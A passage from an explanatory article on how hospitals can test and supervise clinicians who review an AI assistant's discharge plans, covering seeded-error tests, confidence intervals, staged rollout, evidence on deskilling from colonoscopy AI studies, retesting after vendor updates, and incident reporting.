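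One meta-analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which eases the worry that hiding the screens turns the exercise into a memory test. A physician doesn't need to remember whether the potassium was 5.0 or 5.1, so good questions test awareness of the change or the danger.

Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current method, but in *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies of 15 tools used with clinicians and found none they could recommend as the most suitable. One version of SAGAT, for nurse anaesthetists, had high-quality evidence that its questions were relevant, but only weak evidence that they covered everything important.

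The two reviews are compatible, since a method can work well in general while a particular set of questions remains unproven. If a hospital writes its own questions about discharge plans, those will be unproven too. The hospital can reasonably use them to compare two screen designs, or the same ward in March and September, but it has no basis for setting a pass mark.

### A safe test with seeded errors

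Knowing about the patient helps clinicians catch mistakes, and a hospital can directly measure how well they do so. In a seeded-error test, clinicians review plans without knowing which ones contain a planted mistake. If ten physicians each review 20 plans in an hour, and four of each physician's plans contain a mistake, there are 40 chances to catch one. If the hospital uses eight different mistakes, five physicians see each of them, so the hospital can also learn which kinds physicians miss.

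The test should run in a copy of the record system with no connection to the pharmacy. Planting errors in live records would show more natural behaviour, but a physician who missed one could harm a patient.

Several other choices affect whether the result means anything:

- **The errors.** They should include wrong actions, such as restarting spironolactone, and missing ones, such as the repeat blood test. A physician and a pharmacist should confirm in advance that each is a real error and that a reviewer could find it from the record.
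- **The conditions.** Reviewers should have the same screen and the same time per plan as on the ward, and some interruptions.
- **The scoring.** A reviewer catches an error by removing, correcting or holding the dangerous item. Changing the wording around it doesn't count. The organiser should also count sound items that reviewers refused, since someone who refuses everything would catch every wrong order.
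- **The people.** Clinicians should know that the session contains errors and that managers won't use the results to discipline anyone. Each reviewer should see their missed errors afterwards.

A fifth of the plans in this test contain an error, far more than on a ward where the assistant is usually right. If only 1% of plans contained an error, the test would need 4,000 plans to include 40 errors. The higher rate is necessary, but it probably makes reviewers more suspicious than usual, so they may catch a smaller share of errors on the ward than in the test.

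### What 26 out of 40 means

Suppose the physicians catch 26 of the 40 errors, or 65%. A different sample of physicians and errors would give a somewhat different figure, so the hospital needs a range of plausible true rates. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of errors *n* and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

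With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 50% to 78%. If the hospital requires reviewers to catch at least 60% of errors, one test this small can't certify the ward, because its true rate could be 50%. If the requirement is 75%, the test can't show that the ward has failed either, because its true rate could be 78%.

The width of the interval matters for patients. If an assistant prepares 200 actions a day and 1% are wrong, reviewers who catch 65% of the errors would miss about 21 in a 30-day month. They would miss about 13 at the upper end of the interval and about 30 at the lower end.

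The calculation also treats the 40 results as independent, but each physician contributed four, and a careful physician tends to catch more errors. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between results from the same physician, the 40 results carry about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 45% to 81%. It would widen further if five physicians missed the same badly displayed result.

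If reviewers caught 260 of 400 independent errors, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 70%. Few wards can run a test that large, but a hospital can combine results from several wards or repeat smaller sessions over a year. Combining wards could hide poor results in one of them.

An average can also hide a dangerous pattern. If all five physicians who saw the spironolactone error missed it, the hospital should redesign that screen regardless of the overall rate.

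### Why routine figures are a poor substitute

An acceptance rate does not show whether clinicians are catching errors, though hospitals will be tempted to use it because the record already counts acceptances and edits automatically. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 prepared orders, 30 of which are wrong. One ward refuses only the 30 wrong orders, while the other refuses 30 good orders and approves all the wrong ones. Both wards have an acceptance rate of 97%.

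Edit rates and satisfaction surveys are no better. In the simulated inbox study, some physicians edited drafts but left the errors in, and most liked the tool anyway. A change in any of these figures is a good reason to run a proper test, but stable figures don't make the test unnecessary.

### From silent running to wider use

A hospital can introduce an assistant in four stages, so that early mistakes reach few patients or none.

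| Stage | What happens | When to move on | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The assistant works on live records, but only evaluators see its output | Evaluators find no dangerous kind of error that the hospital can't prevent or expect reviewers to catch | An update brings new kinds of errors |
| Simulation | Clinicians review plans with seeded errors and answer questions during pauses | The lower end of the detection interval meets the hospital's minimum, and clinicians know as much as they do after working by hand | Reviewers repeatedly miss a potentially fatal error |
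| Limited use | One ward uses the assistant for a few actions during the day, and a pharmacist checks every medicine order separately | The pharmacist rarely finds serious errors that physicians approved | A dangerous order reaches a patient, or review times fall sharply without explanation |
| Wider use | The hospital adds wards, night shifts or new actions one at a time | Audits and repeat tests stay within the agreed limits | Similar near misses appear on several wards, or an update fails its retest |

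During silent running, new laboratory results arrive while the assistant works, which didn't happen with the simulated records described earlier. Evaluators can check whether the assistant detects a 07:10 result. They can also collect its real mistakes and use them as seeded errors in the next stage, which is a fairer test than using mistakes researchers invent. The output must stay outside the patient's record so nobody relies on it.

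Silent running can't test how well people supervise the assistant, because nobody is supervising it. Simulation can, but the clinicians know that no patient is at risk. The limited stage is therefore the first test of the assistant and its supervisors together in real care, and it needs the extra pharmacist.

The sequence is a practical proposal, and no trial has shown that it prevents harm. It fits the advice in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper by Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026). They recommend that hospitals test a tool locally, preferably in its intended workflow, and set safety thresholds before launch. They also recommend having a plan for pausing the tool, another way to do the work, and, where possible, different people to approve a deployment and run it.

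That separation matters most when the hospital has to return the assistant to an earlier stage. By the time the assistant is on ten wards, managers may be counting on the time it saves. A named person should be able to move it back as soon as it crosses a limit, without first proving that a patient was harmed.

### What happened to skills in colonoscopy

Clinicians who pass these tests at launch may not pass them a year later. The most discussed clinical evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

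In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies, performed the examinations in both periods. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

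The study had no comparison group that never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long inspections took.

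Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved without it. The doctors' skills may have fallen so far that AI only partly compensated, or the patients or the workload may have changed for everyone. The statistical analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't rule out the second explanation.

The largest drop, 12.1 points, was at the centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7%, and unusually high rates often fall back towards the average by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, so the doctors may have been missing mainly less dangerous growths.

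Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost skill. They switched between days with and without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to support become less motivated and focused when it is off. That problem would need a different remedy from lost skill, because practice restores skill but may do little for attention.

A Norwegian trial has since tested the question more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means detection was less likely after the AI period. The ratios allow for differences between individual doctors.

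| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards | Odds ratio, afterwards compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but using it had no lasting effect on their skill. Their detection rate appears to stay higher afterwards because two doctors with high detection rates did about half of the final examinations. The odds ratio corrects for those two doctors' large share.

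The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.70, so a small sample doesn't explain why the trial found no such fall. But the two intervals overlap, and the Norwegian measure didn't count the smallest polyps. Both results could be right if AI use mainly makes doctors overlook those polyps. The Norwegian trial also had no parallel group without AI, and some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

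*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients over three years at one centre in Japan, where half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved.

A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The researchers hadn't assigned patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in hidden ways. But a hospital that tests its reviewers should still count dangerous errors separately, because an assistant could lead people to catch more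 trivial mistakes but fewer serious ones.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats the evidence for loss of skill as an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after study. That seems right for colonoscopy, but there isn't even that much evidence for AI assistants that prepare discharge plans. Finding a polyp is a narrow visual task, while checking a plan involves medicines, history and judgement, so clinicians could lose the skills for it faster, more slowly or not at all.

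Clinicians in training face a risk that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls never-skilling, in which AI does the work they would have learned from. This differs from deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already has. A new doctor who has never compared medicine lists by hand, for example, may not know what a suspicious difference looks like. Comparing this year's trainees with their own earlier results wouldn't reveal the problem, so the hospital should also compare them with trainees who learned without the assistant.

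### Unaided practice, takeover drills and rotation

**Scheduled unaided practice** means clinicians regularly do some of the work without the assistant. The Decoder reports that experts called for this after the Polish study. But the Polish doctors were doing 47% of their later examinations without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. The Japanese centre had AI in only half its rooms, and its detection rate did not fall. Neither study compared different amounts of practice, so it is still unclear how much is enough.

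Having physicians prepare some actions by hand is still worth trying because it takes little extra time and produces useful measurements. In the earlier example of 60 actions a day, preparing six by hand instead of reviewing them for 90 seconds each adds only three minutes a day. If the assistant prepares the same six in the background, the hospital can compare the two sets afterwards to test both the physician and the assistant.

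**Takeover drills** prepare staff in case the assistant fails. The organiser stops the assistant halfway through a simulated discharge, and the team has to work out what the assistant has already done and finish safely by hand. Useful measures include how long the team takes, whether it notices a missing blood test and whether anyone acts on old information. Clinical teams have long practised emergencies in simulators, but the studies discussed here don't test drills for taking over from an AI assistant. The case for them rests on Bainbridge's argument about operators who must suddenly run a plant they have only been watching.

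A drill that only switches the assistant off is too easy, since everyone knows the assistant has failed. Some drills should leave it running with yesterday's results, so that the team has to notice the failure before responding to it.

**Staff rotation** moves clinicians between reviewing the assistant's work and caring for patients without it. It could reduce the boredom of checking and keep skills in use, but it has no comparable clinical evidence behind it. Each change of reviewer also adds a handover and may replace a physician who has known the patient for days and is more likely to notice that something is wrong. Rotating the tasks while keeping the same physician with the patient avoids most of these problems, but in practice this is the same as scheduling unaided work.

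A hospital with limited time should therefore start with a small amount of work without the AI assistant and a few drills each year, and drop anything that makes no difference to its awareness test results.

### Retesting after an update

A vendor can change the model, its instructions or its tools without changing anything on the clinician's screen. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals require vendors to highlight changes that may affect patient safety, and that significant changes trigger a new review.

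Regulatory approval doesn't remove the need for this. The FDA lets manufacturers of some AI devices agree certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub*, a collection of guidance from a US patient-safety organisation, warns that a change can still affect such a device's performance in unexpected ways.

The hospital can keep a fixed set of test charts, including the heart-failure case, and run each new version of the assistant on them several times before release. Running the same charts every week would also reveal changes the vendor didn't announce. The hospital should keep some charts secret from the vendor so that developers can't adjust the software to pass them.

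After a major update, the hospital should repeat the seeded-error test as well as testing the software, because the update may change how the output reads. If the new version explains its plans more fluently, reviewers might miss more errors even if the software makes the same ones as before. The repeat test should use new cases of similar difficulty, because staff remember the old ones.

A small repeat test will detect only the largest changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 65% to 50%, a hospital would need about 170 independent errors in each test. For minor updates, it is more practical to retest the software every time and pool reviewers' results over several months.

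### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can reveal errors that testers didn't think to plant. ECRI accepts and investigates reports of harm involving medical devices, including those that may involve AI, through its Problem Reporting Network. It also publishes a short guide on where to report, how to tell whether a device uses AI and what kinds of events count.

At one ECRI webinar, only 7% of attendees said they knew of a case at their facility in which AI could have contributed to harm or potential harm. The figure comes from people who chose to attend and doesn't measure how often incidents happen. Incidents may be rare, or staff may not recognise them.

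Joyce and colleagues give good reasons to suspect that the second explanation is right. Clinicians may not know that a tool uses AI, and patients, who often notice harm first, usually can't see the tool. Staff may then leave the event unreported or attribute it to something else.

If the patient in the heart-failure case returned to hospital after taking spironolactone, the report might read, "Physician restarted drug without checking potassium." That would be true, and the hospital would file it as a prescribing error. The report wouldn't mention that an assistant had prepared the order from an old list, or that the approval screen had shown the previous day's potassium result. The hospital might send the physician for more training and leave the assistant unchanged.

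Duke's health system has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer and a member of the AI oversight team investigate alongside the people responsible for the tool. A separate database collects complaints that aren't safety events, such as a poor fit with the ward's routine. Dashboards show the number and severity of problems for each tool and location, adjusted for scale.

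The flag works only if the person filing the report knows that AI was involved. The record system could do better by automatically checking whether an assistant prepared any order named in the report and, if so, attaching the log and the saved approval screen. Duke's white paper draws on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators, and doesn't measure whether flags reduce harm.

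Near misses are even more likely to go unreported. A physician who removes spironolactone before signing may consider it ordinary editing and not report it, although the same error could reach another patient the next day. Joyce and colleagues suggest simple feedback buttons for strange or inaccurate output. For dangerous drugs, the hospital could treat every refusal as a possible near miss and have a pharmacist review a sample.

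A hospital also shouldn't treat a low number of reports as proof of safety, or a rise after it introduces the flag as proof of danger. In the earlier example, the test result implied that reviewers miss about 21 errors a month. If the ward files two reports in a month, most of the other errors may have been harmless, or nobody may have noticed them. To find out which, a pharmacist can check a random sample of approved orders against the full record each month.
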